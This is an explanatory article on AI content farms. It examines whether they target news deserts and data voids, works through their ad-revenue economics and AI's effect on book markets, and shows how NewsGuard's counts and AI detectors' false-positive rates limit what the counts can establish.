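# AI content farms and underserved information niches

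## What are AI content farms and underserved niches?

An AI content farm is a website or channel that publishes mostly AI-generated material in bulk, with little human editing and without disclosing its use of AI. One example is the *Ashland Daily Tidings*, an Oregon newspaper that opened in 1876 and closed in 2023. Van Wing reported in *Southern Oregon newspaper taken over by AI* (2024) that someone unknown revived its website almost immediately, and that by late 2024 the site was publishing 250 to 400 articles a month, apparently by using software to reword other outlets' stories.

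A common explanation of where AI content farms appear is that they enter underserved niches. An underserved niche is a place, topic or language in which people seek information but few reliable sources supply it. Examples include a county whose newspaper has closed, a fan community, or a smaller language. The explanation usually combines three claims, about where farms set up, who ends up reading them, and whether more reliable content would drive them out.

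### Farms and their neighbours

The definition excludes much AI-written text. According to Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, the news-rating company NewsGuard had identified 3,006 farms in 16 languages by March 2026, and it does not count newsrooms that use AI under effective human oversight. Such newsrooms are common, especially among small papers. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reported that 9.3% of articles in papers with a circulation below 100,000 were wholly or partly AI-generated, compared with 1.7% in larger ones.

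NewsGuard lists advertising revenue and propaganda as the purposes of AI content farms. The money mostly comes from programmatic advertising, the automated sale of ad space, in which the advertiser usually does not choose the individual site. This is how ads from Google's network came to run beside articles on the revived *Tidings*.

Pink slime sites, which predate AI content farms, pose as local newspapers while publishing templated, partisan or paid-for material. The network Metric Media created an estimated 1,200 of them. The categories overlap, and people in the field use the labels loosely. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, applied "pink slime" to Prism News, a startup that ran more than 200 AI-written sites in 2026, some for local news and some for hobbies such as bonsai and sourdough baking. Interlochen Public Radio's *Michigan’s newest newsrooms are AI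 machines built on others’ reporting* (2026) describes the operation in detail. Prism is a borderline content farm because it had a page disclosing its use of AI. But its Michigan stories ran under the bylines of nearly 40 nonexistent journalists, and readers who never opened the disclosure page would have had little reason to suspect that AI wrote them.

Prism's founders made the niche argument in their launch announcement, which cited 213 American counties with no local news source and another 1,524 with only one. A news desert is a county or community with no locally based source of news, though some studies count only newspapers and so find more deserts. Yet one of the Prism sites appeared in Grand Traverse County, Michigan, which was not a desert. It had working reporters, and Prism's software rewrote their stories. The *Tidings* case is similar. Ashland had lost its old paper, but the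 paper's former editor was running a nonprofit replacement, Ashland.News. A farm that relies on rewriting local stories has little to work with in a county with no reporters. Farms may still seek out places with thin coverage, but this suggests that the places with the least coverage may not suit them best.

### Data voids

The niche explanation is based on work on search engines. A data void is a search query for which little or no reliable content exists, so whatever anyone publishes ranks easily. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term in 2018 and developed it with the researcher danah boyd.

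*Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) begins with Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. Bing and Google both reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page held mostly entries that services such as AccuWeather and City-Data generate for every town in the country, along with a few news stories and court records. Search engines can only rank pages that exist, so a new page about Harrold-Oklaunion with a little search optimisation can reach the first page of results relatively easily, while one about basketball has an enormous number of competitors. Later pages of results matter little, since fewer than 3% of Bing queries led a user to the second page.

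That report sorted voids into three types. The 2019 edition of Golebiewski and boyd's *Data Voids* has five, and later researchers have mostly kept to them:

- Breaking news. In November 2017 a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, a town few people had ever searched for. Before reporters had published much, activists on Twitter and Reddit were tying the town's name to "Antifa", and within hours the false link had reached the front page of search results.
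- Strategic new terms. Members of conspiracy forums coined "crisis actors" for the survivors and parents of the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting. The phrase broke into national news six years later, after another shooting, as the Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe recounts.
- Outdated terms. Activists and institutions came to write less about "social justice" under that name, while people went on searching for it. Hostile writers supplied the fresh pages, many of them about "social justice warriors".
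- Fragmented concepts. During a Vatican scandal in 2018, "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" initially returned separate clusters of pages with different political slants.
- Problematic queries. "Did the Holocaust happen?" has brought up deniers' pages, because authoritative sources seldom address the question in that form.

The last three examples appear in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026). The boundaries between the types are unclear. Guerra and colleagues treat "black on white crime", a phrase that white supremacists promoted, as a strategic new term, whereas the 2018 report grouped it with problematic searches.

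All five types describe openings for someone pushing a message. Harrold-Oklaunion fits none of them, although a small town with permanently sparse results is probably closer to what an ad-funded farm usually targets. But when Golebiewski and boyd checked Bing searches for the town in February 2018, they found very few and suspected that most were their own. A void earns ad money, and counts as an underserved niche, only if people search for it.

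The theory is also about queries, but much online reading doesn't start with one. A recommender, the software that chooses what a feed shows a user who has not searched for anything, can bring readers to a farm even on subjects where reliable pages are plentiful. A web-searching chatbot, a language model that looks up web pages and writes an answer from them, does depend on queries, so it can fall into the same voids as a search engine. Guerra and colleagues point out that its users may find this harder to notice, because they read one fluent answer instead of a results page full of obscure blogs and forums.

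### From Demand Media to language models

Publishers built businesses on unanswered searches well before language models could write. Demand Media, which started in California in 2006, chose its topics by formula, as the *Wired* reporter Daniel Roth explained in WNYC Studios' *News Ex Machina*. An algorithm looked for words that many people searched for, that advertisers paid well to appear beside, and that few existing pages covered. One such pair was "cake" and "butterfly". A second algorithm found longer searches containing both words, and proofreaders paid eight cents a headline turned the result into "How to Make Butterflies for Cake Decorating". A freelancer then wrote the article for $15, and a copy editor checked it for $2.50. The article cost less than $18 in total, and around 2009 the company was producing about 4,000 pieces a day.

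Demand's formula included ad revenue and search traffic as well as scarcity. Reason's *Where Can I Donate A Car In Dallas?* quotes the company's reasoning for a Demand article of the same name. Advertisers bid $15 or $20 for a single click on "donate a car", 17% of people were inclined to click an ad when they saw the word "car", and there was "very little competition". One click was worth about as much as the article cost to produce. The title specified Dallas only because that was where people were searching.

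Roth added that hard news did not pay, because keyword advertisers wanted their ads beside content that leads to a purchase. This matters for the niche explanation because the thinly covered topics that help sell products such as tyres are often not the ones a community badly needs covered, and a farm that follows ad prices will choose the topics that sell.

Critics gave Demand the label "content farm". Its revenue reached $253 million in 2010. In February 2011 Google changed its ranking software, in an update called Panda, to favour higher-quality pages. Demand's search referrals fell by 20% and page views at eHow, its most popular site, by 12%, according to Mangalindan (2011), in *Analysts like Demand Media. Its writers?*

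Template software could replace most of the writers. Pink slime networks used it, sometimes alongside cheap labour, to scrape and reword other outlets' stories, but templates work best when the facts come in a fixed format, as with weather, sports scores or house prices. Language models, which spread widely from late 2022, removed the need for that format. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the share of web pages containing AI-generated or AI-edited text rose from near zero before 2022 to about 24% in August 2026, based on a sample of 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected for detection errors. The share was 27.5% on the sites with the fewest important links pointing to them and 11.6% on the best connected sites.

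Those figures cover more than content farms. The estimate includes pages that a person wrote and a chatbot only polished, and the poorly connected sites include those of a German hair salon and a dog-walking service in Louisville.

### Four kinds of thinness

"Thin coverage" can mean at least four things, and a farm gains something different from each.

When nobody reliable has written about an event, such as a county meeting, a content farm has to invent the story, fill in a template or take material from elsewhere.

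Sometimes there is no source in the reader's language. Good guidance on a medicine may exist in English while a Tagalog speaker finds almost nothing in Tagalog. A farm can translate the English page at almost no cost, but so can an honest publisher, which makes this gap unusually cheap to close. Visokay and colleagues found a higher share of AI text on English pages than on pages in other languages, so a lack of sources does not always lead to a large amount of machine text.

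Just after an event, no source has covered it yet. The standard example is the 2017 church shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas. Golebiewski and boyd expect legitimate reporting to fill these data voids eventually, so a content farm's advantage comes from publishing quickly and lasts for hours or days.

The remaining kind of thin niche has too few sources for a very large demand. In October 2026 the New Jersey site centraljersey.com carried an article asking whether the footballer Lionel Messi was at that night's Ballon d'Or ceremony. The byline was that of Steven Bassin, a sports reporter who had left the company almost four years earlier and who says he did not write it. Readers already have reliable coverage of Messi, but the site could exploit a demand so large that one more page might still find readers. It is doubtful that such a niche should be called "thin". If it should, almost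 any popular subject qualifies, and the claim that farms enter thin niches becomes very hard to refute.

### Three claims

Placement is where farms set up, which researchers measure by counting sites or channels in each niche. Exposure is how much farm content the people in a niche see or read. Crowding out is a fall in farms' visibility, readership or profit that added reliable content causes. (Mahadevan uses the same phrase for the reverse process, in which farms take clicks and ad money from real newsrooms.)

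An invented example shows how the first two can come apart:

- County A has 10,000 residents, no newspaper and ten farm sites, which get 100 local visits a month, or one per hundred residents.
- City B has 1,000,000 residents, three newspapers and two farm sites, which get 500,000 local visits a month, or one per two residents.

The county without a newspaper has five times as many farms as the city, so the placement claim is true in this case. But the exposure claim is false, because a city resident sees fifty times as much of the farms' output as a county resident does.

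In actual cases, too, the link between AI content farms and underserved places is loose. *Are AI bots running these Philadelphia and New Jersey news sites?* (Binswanger and Comber-Wilen, 2026) covers several suspected AI sites, including centraljersey.com, that use the names of established local papers in and around Philadelphia. Another site, London News North, ran a story about a school in Enfield becoming flats for the elderly, but the school was in Enfield, Connecticut, according to *A group of AI-generated local news websites is confusing British and American* (Tameez, 2026). Neither Philadelphia nor London is a news desert. A few cases like these cannot refute a general tendency, but they do show that farms have other reasons for choosing a place, and a trusted old name is an obvious one. One newcomer to Ashland mistook the fake *Tidings* for the original because the old paper's delivery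 boxes were still standing around town.

AI articles can get high exposure even where there is no apparent local gap. A company called Brown Brothers Media bought struggling publications, including *VegOut* and *Space Daily*, and filled them with AI articles. These often appeared at the very top of the "For You" tab in Google News, according to Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026), in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites and Turns Them Into AI-Powered*. That tab recommends articles, and its users had not typed a query that lacked good answers.

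Crowding out is the hardest of the three to establish, because farms shrink for many reasons. Demand Media lost traffic when Google changed its ranking. Brown Brothers stopped publishing after journalists exposed it. Interlochen Public Radio's *Prism News disappears into thin air* (2026) reported that all 200 of Prism's sites were gone by August 2026, after only a few months of operation. None of these looks like a reliable newcomer taking a farm's readers. In Ashland, the nonprofit replacement was growing while the fake *Tidings* was still online. The fake may have been losing readers all along, but no outsider knows its traffic.

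Golebiewski and boyd nonetheless make a reasonable case for adding good pages. If a search engine removes a bad page and there is no good one to replace it, another bad page can easily move up. Their own example shows what can still go wrong. The white supremacist who murdered nine churchgoers in Charleston in 2015 had found racist sites by searching for "black on white crime". After the murders, journalists wrote about the phrase and its search results became more varied, but white nationalists then began promoting a different phrase.

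## Why can a machine-written site profit where a newsroom cannot?

A county can have too few readers to pay for a reporter and still have enough to pay for a website that costs almost nothing to fill. A publisher that lives on advertising has reason to enter a niche when:

*revenue per view × share of views captured × total views in the niche > fixed cost + (cost per article × number of articles)*

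Revenue per view is what advertisers pay each time someone opens a page, usually quoted per thousand views. Total views is the number of times people open pages on the subject in a year, across all publishers, and the share captured is the fraction of those views that this publisher gets. The fixed cost stays the same however much the publisher produces. For a newsroom it is mostly salaries, and for a farm it may be little more than the price of a domain name. The cost per article is what one more article adds, such as a freelancer's fee or the charge for using a language model.

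### A county and a crowded topic

Suppose people in a rural county view 600,000 pages of local news a year, and advertisers pay $10 per thousand views. Those views would bring in $6,000 a year. A newsroom that costs $150,000 a year would lose $144,000 even if it captured every view.

A farm that captures 10% of the views earns $600. It publishes 20 articles a day, or 7,300 a year, at 5 cents each, and pays $20 for a domain, so it spends $385 and keeps $215. Few people would run a business for $215, but the same software can cover 1,000 similar counties, for a profit of $215,000.

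The margin is thin, since each article gets about eight views and needs five to cover its cost. If the operator spent 25 cents an article on better drafts, the farm would cost $1,845 a year and would need almost 31% of the county's views to break even. A small niche may therefore earn enough to cover only the cheapest machine text.

Real start-up costs are higher than $20, but still low. *How I Built an AI-Powered, Self-Running Propaganda Machine for $105* (The Wall Street Journal, 2024) describes how a writer with no expertise launched, in two days, an automated local news site that could publish thousands of articles a day. A 404 Media reporter spent $365.63 in 2024 on an automated technology news site built by a freelancer in Turkey. It published 53 articles in one day, including a copy of a story the reporter had written for 404 Media that day.

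A start-up cost of $365.63 would make a farm that covered only one county unprofitable, but spread over 1,000 counties, it adds 37 cents to each. A newsroom can't spread its main cost, reporters' time, this way because a reporter can't attend meetings in two counties at once.

The example is unfair to newsrooms in that it leaves out their other income. The newsroom in the example would need 25 cents a view to cover its costs from advertising alone, but it could also cover them with 1,500 readers paying $100 a year, or with donations. A paywall turns readers away, though, which reduces advertising income. O'Connor (2024) argues in *Watch Out* that AI sites attract programmatic advertising more easily because they typically have no paywall and no journalists to pay.

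The arithmetic so far supports the niche explanation, but the same condition also supports a rival prediction. If a national topic, such as a famous footballer, draws 100 million views a year at the same ad price, a farm needs to capture only 0.06% of them to match the 60,000 views it got in the county.

| | Newsroom, county | Farm, county | Farm, crowded topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total views | 600,000 | 600,000 | 100,000,000 |
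| Share captured | 100% | 10% | 0.06% |
| Revenue | $6,000 | $600 | $600 |
| Cost | $150,000 | $385 | $385 |
| Profit or loss | −$144,000 | $215 | $215 |

The farm earns more from the crowded topic if its share there is above 0.06%. Cheap production explains how a farm can survive in a county with few readers, but not why it would choose to cover one.

Which prediction is right depends mainly on how fast the farm's share of views falls as competition rises. The crowded topic gets about 167 times as many views as the county, so at equal costs and ad prices, the county is the better choice only if the farm's share there would be more than 167 times as large. That is plausible when readers arrive through search and the county's name is a data void, but less so when they arrive through a feed, where one lucky article could bring in 60,000 views. The choice therefore depends heavily on how platforms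 rank new sites.

The number of sites matters too. An operator with one site can look for the single best topic, but 1,000 sites can't all cover it, because at 0.06% of its views each, they would need 60% in total. Some would have to cover other topics, probably popular ones first, and eventually places like the county.

Thin niches also fill up quickly. Suppose farms keep arriving until the next one would lose money, and together they capture 10% of views in the county but only 1% in the crowded topic. The county then has room for one farm, and the crowded topic has room for 25. A researcher who counted sites would conclude that farms prefer crowded topics, but one who counted sites per million views would conclude the opposite, because the county has nearly seven times as many by that measure.

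### Why some niches have no newsroom

The newsroom's problem in the example is an old one in economics. *Preference Externalities* (Waldfogel, 1999) illustrates it with someone who wants Afghan food in Fargo, North Dakota. A restaurant has fixed costs, so it opens only if enough other people in Fargo want Afghan food too. When fixed costs are large and tastes differ, people with unusual tastes go without, however much they would enjoy the product. Waldfogel later called this "the tyranny of the market", according to Knowledge at Wharton.

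Extra customers with different tastes can even leave existing customers worse off. In a version of Waldfogel's example, a fruit seller needs ten customers to stay open. Five people in town eat only apples, and five prefer bananas but will settle for apples, so an apple seller survives. Then five people arrive who eat only bananas. A banana seller opens and draws ten customers, and the apple seller, left with five, closes. The people who eat only apples then have nowhere in town to buy fruit they like.

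Waldfogel tested the theory on radio, using 1997 data from 246 American markets. The number of stations aimed at Black listeners rose with the local Black population but did not rise, and may have fallen, with the white population. How much a group listened depended on how many stations served it. In *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities*, Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2016) later estimated that the stations on the air were those a planner would have chosen if the planner valued white listeners' satisfaction two to three times as much as Black listeners'.

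The theory explains why underserved niches exist, and it also implies that cheaper production should help the people in them. If a fruit seller needs only one customer instead of ten, the town in the example gets both kinds of seller. In 1999 Waldfogel expected satellite and internet technology to help people whose tastes differ from their neighbours'. A 2007 post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy went further, suggesting that markets might in theory supply too much variety where fixed costs are low, and gave websites as its example.

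*Product Quality and Market Size* (Berry and Waldfogel, 2003) compares how quality varies with market size for restaurants and daily newspapers. A restaurant improves its food largely by spending more on each meal, so good and bad restaurants can coexist in a big city. A newspaper improves by spending more on fixed costs, such as reporters, and the average quality of papers rises with the size of the market. Language models have made articles very cheap to produce, but they have reduced the cost of sending someone to a county meeting much less. A small county can now support pages of text about itself, but it is still far too small to support the reporting that would make them worth reading.

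Established publishers can use the same savings. Patch, an American network of local news sites, sends local newsletters that its AI assembles from other outlets' reporting. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the software sometimes takes news from the wrong city, and readers complain every week that they have received news about the wrong Springfield. Low production costs let honest publishers as well as content farms serve places with little news coverage, though with some of the same weaknesses.

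O'Connor describes a vicious cycle in which AI sites take advertising from local newsrooms, which then cut staff. Waldfogel's banana seller shows how this could happen. But in the county example, a newsroom that lost a tenth of its views to a farm would lose only $600, or 0.4% of its costs. That newsroom was unprofitable before the farm arrived, though the damage could be serious for one that was close to breaking even or faced many farms.

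### What cheap writing did to books

Amazon's lists of new ebooks give an unusually full record of what people produce once writing becomes cheap. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) counts English-language releases in 30 categories. Amazon added about 100,000 titles a month from 2020 to mid-2022 and more than 300,000 a month at the peak in late 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel also ran an AI detector on the first 1,000 words of about 48,000 books. The share containing AI text was close to zero until 2023 and passed 60% during 2025.

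Growth in releases varied widely by category. From each category's busiest month in 2022 to its busiest in 2025, releases rose 9.1-fold in travel, 6.9-fold in sports and outdoors, 5.3-fold in self-help and 4.5-fold in computers and technology. They rose only 1.3-fold in literature and fiction, and fell slightly in education and teaching.

The fastest-growing categories are mostly practical nonfiction, similar to the topics Demand Media's algorithm used to choose. None is an obscure subject, which is some evidence against the idea that cheap writing goes to neglected subjects. But the categories are too broad to settle this, because "Travel" includes both guides to Paris, which has many already, and the only guide to a small town. A high growth rate also doesn't mean that a category has many new books, since one that started small can multiply easily.

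Quality fell on average. Reimers and Waldfogel measured quality mainly by how many readers had rated a book, which tracks sales fairly well. After adjusting for the books' age and comparing titles from the same category and month, they found that books with AI text attracted about 61% fewer ratings than books without. Their average star rating was also lower, at 4.22 against 4.46. Most of the gap in the number of ratings arose because authors whose earlier books had sold poorly were more likely to use AI. Just over a third of the gap remained when they compared books by the same author. The gap also narrowed between 2023 and 2025.

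Readers still gained something, because the larger number of new books included more that were moderately good. These ranked below the 200 most-used new titles in each category and month, which were no better than before. In May 2026 Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that AI books had raised consumer surplus, the value readers get beyond what they pay, by about 7% in 2025. In a later revision, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, they describe the gain only as modest.

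Some authors published an extreme number of books. In the January 2026 version of their paper, Reimers and Waldfogel found one with 456 titles in eight subcategories. Readers had rated those books 37 times in all. Like the strategy of the thousand counties, this one relies on a tiny return from each title, but here the returns may not have covered even the small cost of production. Because entry costs so little, people can afford to guess wrong, so the presence of machine-written material in a niche is weak evidence that the niche is profitable.

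### Programmatic advertising

In May and June 2023, NewsGuard analysts found 393 programmatic ads for 141 major brands on 55 AI-written sites. Google had served 356 of the ads. Brewster, Fishman and Xu published these figures in *Funding the Next Generation of Content Farms* on 26 June 2023. NewsGuard cited them again when it launched a detection service in March 2026, so readers could easily mistake them for current figures.

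The finding shows that large companies were paying for farms, almost certainly without knowing it, but Brewster and colleagues didn't estimate how much. They also counted only brands whose owners had at least $500 million in annual revenue. NewsGuard sells lists that help advertisers avoid such sites, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. The Association of National Advertisers, a trade body, had estimated that advertisers spent $13 billion a year on "made-for-advertising" sites of all kinds, according to MediaPost's *Study Finds AI News Sites Proliferating, Underwritten By Blue-Chip Advertisers*, but the share that went to AI sites is unknown.

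More recent cases suggest that content farms still earn advertising money. In October 2025, a farm called "News 24" published a false story that Coca-Cola, which was not a Super Bowl sponsor, had threatened to withdraw its sponsorship. NewsGuard found ads for Expedia, AT&T and several other large brands beside the story.

Programmatic ads weaken Demand Media's old reason for avoiding hard news, because advertisers largely target the reader rather than the subject. Someone reading about a school board can see the same car-hire ad as someone reading about holidays. This makes a county's readers more valuable to a farm than they were in 2010, but it also makes readers elsewhere valuable whatever they read about, which favours general sites that publish as much as possible. World-Today-News.com, one of the sites in the 2023 investigation, published about 8,600 articles in a week.

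A farm can also raise its revenue per view by putting more ads on each page. Brewster and colleagues found 15 Google ad slots in one article on a food site. With enough slots, a niche that looks too small at $10 per thousand views may become worth entering.

### Platform payouts

Some platforms pay producers directly. Amazon's Kindle Unlimited gives subscribers a large library for a monthly fee, and authors compete for borrows, which earn them a share of a common pool of money. Borrowing a book costs subscribers nothing extra, so they lose little by trying an unknown author. The best niche for a bulk producer is therefore one whose fans read constantly and accept books that are similar to each other.

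Genre fiction fits that description. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked the full text of 14,419 mostly self-published romance, mystery, fantasy and other genre novels for AI writing and matched the books to sales data. Books with more than 25% AI text made up 20% of the titles but earned only 11.3% of revenue, counting pre-orders and the first 90 days on sale. Their share of all sales nevertheless rose from near zero in early 2023 to about 20% in mid-2026. The highest-earning one brought in $643,000 before Amazon's cut.

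Authors released AI books in large numbers even in these crowded markets. One, using the name Coral Hart, reportedly released more than 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in a year and sold roughly 50,000 copies. That is about 250 copies a title, which would be poor sales for a novel that took a year to write but may be good for one that took an afternoon.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also argue that this flood dilutes the market. Within their sample, the number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew 8.9-fold. Part of that gap arises because the sample contains no books published before 2023, so it starts almost empty and then accumulates older titles whose sales have faded. Comparing books over the same launch period is more convincing. Revenue per selling title fell in six of eight genres between the 2023 and 2025 releases, and in seven among books with no AI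 text.

Reimers and Waldfogel, by contrast, found no sign that AI had displaced established authors, whose output had risen. The two results are compatible, since authors can publish more books while earning less from each. The books without AI text also held a smaller lead in genres where more titles were in Kindle Unlimited, as one would expect if the books compete for the same borrows. This is only a correlation, and those genres may differ in other ways.

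### Search reputation for sale

A site that search engines already trust can sell links and articles. A business may pay for a link that raises its own pages in the results, or for a flattering article that will rank when somebody searches for its name. The site's income then depends on the number of customers and the fee, and only indirectly on readers. At the ad prices in the county example, one article sold for $100 earns the same as 10,000 views.

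An abandoned newspaper's web address may be worth buying because other sites have linked to it for years, whether or not the town it served still has local news. For an operator paid to improve a customer's reputation, the niche may be searches for that customer's name. Few reliable pages exist about most small businesses and private individuals, so a handful of favourable articles can fill the first page of results. WLRN (2026) found that the South Florida Standard's journalists were AI inventions, and the site reportedly had ties to an online-reputation firm.

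### Political and corporate sponsors

A sponsor's payment adds a lump sum to a site's revenue. If the sum is large enough to cover the site's costs, entering a niche can be worthwhile even with no readers.

Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) describes an email that Nathan Calvin, a vice president of the advocacy group Encode, received from "Michael Chen" of The Wire by Acutus. Chen offered only a written interview, with loaded questions, for an article that already had a title. Calvin passed the email to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, who concluded that AI had probably written both the email and most of the site. Such a site can serve a client by publishing an article that looks independent and that others can cite, even if few people find it on their own.

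Governments and parties have similar uses for such sites. NewsGuard links 358 of the farms on its list, or about 12%, to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation that imitates local newspapers in the United States and Europe. Cordeiro's *Micro-Targeted Pseudo-Local News* examined Metric Media's output from 2019 to 2024 and found a great deal of algorithmically generated content and a partisan agenda. It also found limited reader engagement, which would have given an ad-funded network good reason to close.

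Sponsors choose places for their political value. Columbia Journalism Review's *One Super PAC’s Curious Reliance on a Short-Lived, Lavishly Funded Quasi-News Site* describes the Sentinel, a pro-Democratic site that operated in Michigan during a close contest for the state legislature. The case is about political money, not AI, but the same incentive applies to a machine-written site. To such a sponsor, a marginal district with three newspapers is worth more than a safe one with none. If a contested county is also a news desert, a cluster of sites there may reflect the election more than the lack of news.

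## How are AI content farms counted, and can the counts show concentration?

The most widely quoted count of AI content farms is NewsGuard's, which rose from 49 sites in May 2023 to 3,749 in June 2026. Some of that growth may come from better searching. A list like this can show that farms are numerous, but not that they are concentrated in underserved niches, because that depends on how common they are elsewhere.

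### From error messages to a detector

NewsGuard first identified AI content farms by searching for chatbot error messages that some sites had published without noticing. Chatbots that refused or failed a request often produced stock phrases such as "as an AI language model". In April 2023, NewsGuard's analysts searched for these phrases on Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and a media monitoring service. When they found one, they looked for more AI phrases elsewhere on the site and ran its articles through GPTZero, a commercial AI detector. Sadeghi and Arvanitis (2023), in *Rise of the Newsbots*, reported 49 sites in seven languages, all of which had published at least one error message. One such message appeared in a CountyLocalNews.com headline about a death.

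Searching for phrases like "as an AI language model" raises few false alarms, because a reporter is unlikely to write one by accident. But it misses operators who delete such phrases, which a simple text filter can do. It may also catch farms in some niches more often than in others. Someone running 1,000 county sites that nobody checks is more likely to leave such a phrase online than someone running a single sports site, so the search could make local farms look more common than they are.

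On 19 May NewsGuard (2023) set out four criteria. To count as a farm, a site must meet all of them:

- There is clear evidence that AI produces a substantial portion of the content.
- There is strong evidence that the site publishes it without significant human oversight.
- An average reader could assume that human writers or journalists produced it.
- The site does not clearly disclose that AI did.

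The criteria give no percentage for "substantial". NewsGuard counted pink slime sites separately in 2024.

In March 2026 NewsGuard launched a system with Pangram Labs, which makes AI detectors. Pangram's software flags news and information sites where much of the text appears to be AI-generated. NewsGuard's analysts then check the flagged sites for disclosure, human bylines and other context, and remove false alarms, according to Trend Hunter's *NewsGuard Partners With Pangram to Launch AI Content Farm Tool* (2026).

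The launch announcement listed three criteria, omitting the one on human oversight, although Sadeghi and colleagues still listed all four on NewsGuard's tracker five days later. A newspaper that used AI heavily without disclosing it, and had an editor check every story, would not be a farm under the four criteria but might be one under the three. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* describes a manual check of 200 newspaper articles flagged for AI use, only seven of which disclosed it. Small newspapers use more AI than large ones, so dropping the oversight criterion could add "farms" to the count in places with few other news sources.

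Pangram sells its detector and NewsGuard sells its list, so both benefit if the problem looks large, though they would also lose customers if the list included many legitimate publishers.

### What the growth figures show

NewsGuard itself published most of the counts below, including the 150 sites in its tracker at launch (NewsGuard, 2023). The December 2023 figure appeared in The Guardian Nigeria, and the count of 966 appeared in The Decoder's *NewsGuard identifies nearly 1,000 unreliable AI bot websites in 16 languages*.

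| Date | Farms on the list | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2023 | 49 | 7 |
| 19 May 2023 | 125 | 10 |
| 8 June 2023 | 150 | – |
| December 2023 | about 600 | – |
| Before November 2024 | 966 | 16 |
| 11 November 2024 | 1,121 | – |
| March 2026 | 3,006 | 16 |
| 23 June 2026 | 3,749 | 16 |

The first two rows show how much a count can depend on the effort put into counting. The list more than doubled in 18 days, and the number of farms on the web is unlikely to have grown that fast.

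In March 2026 NewsGuard said that the list had more than doubled over the past year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. Both statements can be true only if the faster rate was recent, because twelve months at 300 would have added 3,600 sites, and the whole list had 3,006. To have doubled, the list must have gained at least 1,503 sites during the year, or about 125 a month. It probably gained no more than 1,885, or 157 a month, because it already contained 1,121 sites in November 2024.

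The list still grew more slowly than the stated rate afterwards. The latest count, which Sadeghi and colleagues published on 23 June 2026, was 743 higher than in mid-March, an increase of about 230 a month. This is net growth, so NewsGuard may have found more new farms than that if it also removed sites that had closed.

The new detector probably explains part of the rise. Trend Hunter, citing the trade magazine Adweek, reported that the companies tested it for more than six months before the launch, so it was in use for at least half of the year in which the list doubled. Between June 2023 and November 2024, probably before that testing began, NewsGuard added about 57 sites a month. At that pace, the list would have reached about 2,030 by March 2026. The thousand or so sites above that number could be farms that the old method would have missed, farms that did not exist before, or both.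 NewsGuard could tell them apart by running the detector on archived copies of each site to date its first AI articles.

Studies that start from a sample of the whole web suggest that much of the growth is real. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) found that sites with mostly machine-written prose made up 2.0% of the sites first archived in late 2022 and 25.0% of those first archived in early 2025. This category is much broader than content farms, since it includes plumbers and clinics that used AI to write their own websites. Growth rates estimated by Visokay and colleagues imply that the share of web pages with AI text roughly doubled, from about 11% in January 2025 to 24% in August 2026. NewsGuard's list more than tripled between November 2024 and June 2026, so it grew faster than AI text in general. This could be because the detector helped find more sites or because farms adopted AI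 faster than other publishers did.

### How many flags are wrong?

A detector can correctly classify almost every legitimate site and still produce many false positives, because there are so many legitimate sites. Suppose it scans 100,000 sites, of which 2,000 (2%) are farms. If it catches 95% of the farms and wrongly flags 1% of the other 98,000 sites, it flags 1,900 farms and 980 legitimate sites. About a third of the 2,880 flagged sites are therefore not farms.

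| False-alarm rate | Farms flagged | Other sites flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | 1,900 | 78 | 4% |
| 1% | 1,900 | 980 | 34% |
| 3% | 1,900 | 2,940 | 61% |

The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how common farms are. If 20% of the sites were farms, a 1% false-alarm rate would make only 4% of the flags wrong. If a researcher uses one detector everywhere, its flags will therefore be least trustworthy in the niches with the fewest farms.

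Human review can correct only false positives. Analysts could check 2,880 flagged sites and remove the 980 honest ones, but they would not see the 100 farms the detector missed. NewsGuard's list is probably fairly accurate about the sites on it but much less complete than its precise total suggests.

Measured false-alarm rates for the best commercial detectors are well below 1%. The newspaper audit, which Pangram employees helped write, cites Pangram's own figure of 0.001% on news articles and a rate of 0.08% from a separate test by Jabarian and Imas. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, when there was very little AI text online, and it flagged two. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human and 200 AI texts, and neither made a mistake. That last test is too small to rule out a 1% false-alarm rate, since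 a detector with that rate would still get all 200 human texts right about 13% of the time.

These rates rise when a researcher counts partial AI use. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports tests of both detectors on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT existed. False alarms were rare when only the label "AI" counted, but much more common when "mixed" counted too. The detectors also disagree with each other. In the newspaper audit, GPTZero agreed with 98.4% of Pangram's "human" labels but only 78.4% of its "AI" labels, probably in part because the two treat mixed text differently.

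Free detectors are less reliable. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* compared Pangram's open model with a commercial one on 62,370 pages. The two models agreed on 96% of them, but most pages are human-written, so two detectors would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. Pew warned against treating the result for any single page as definitive.

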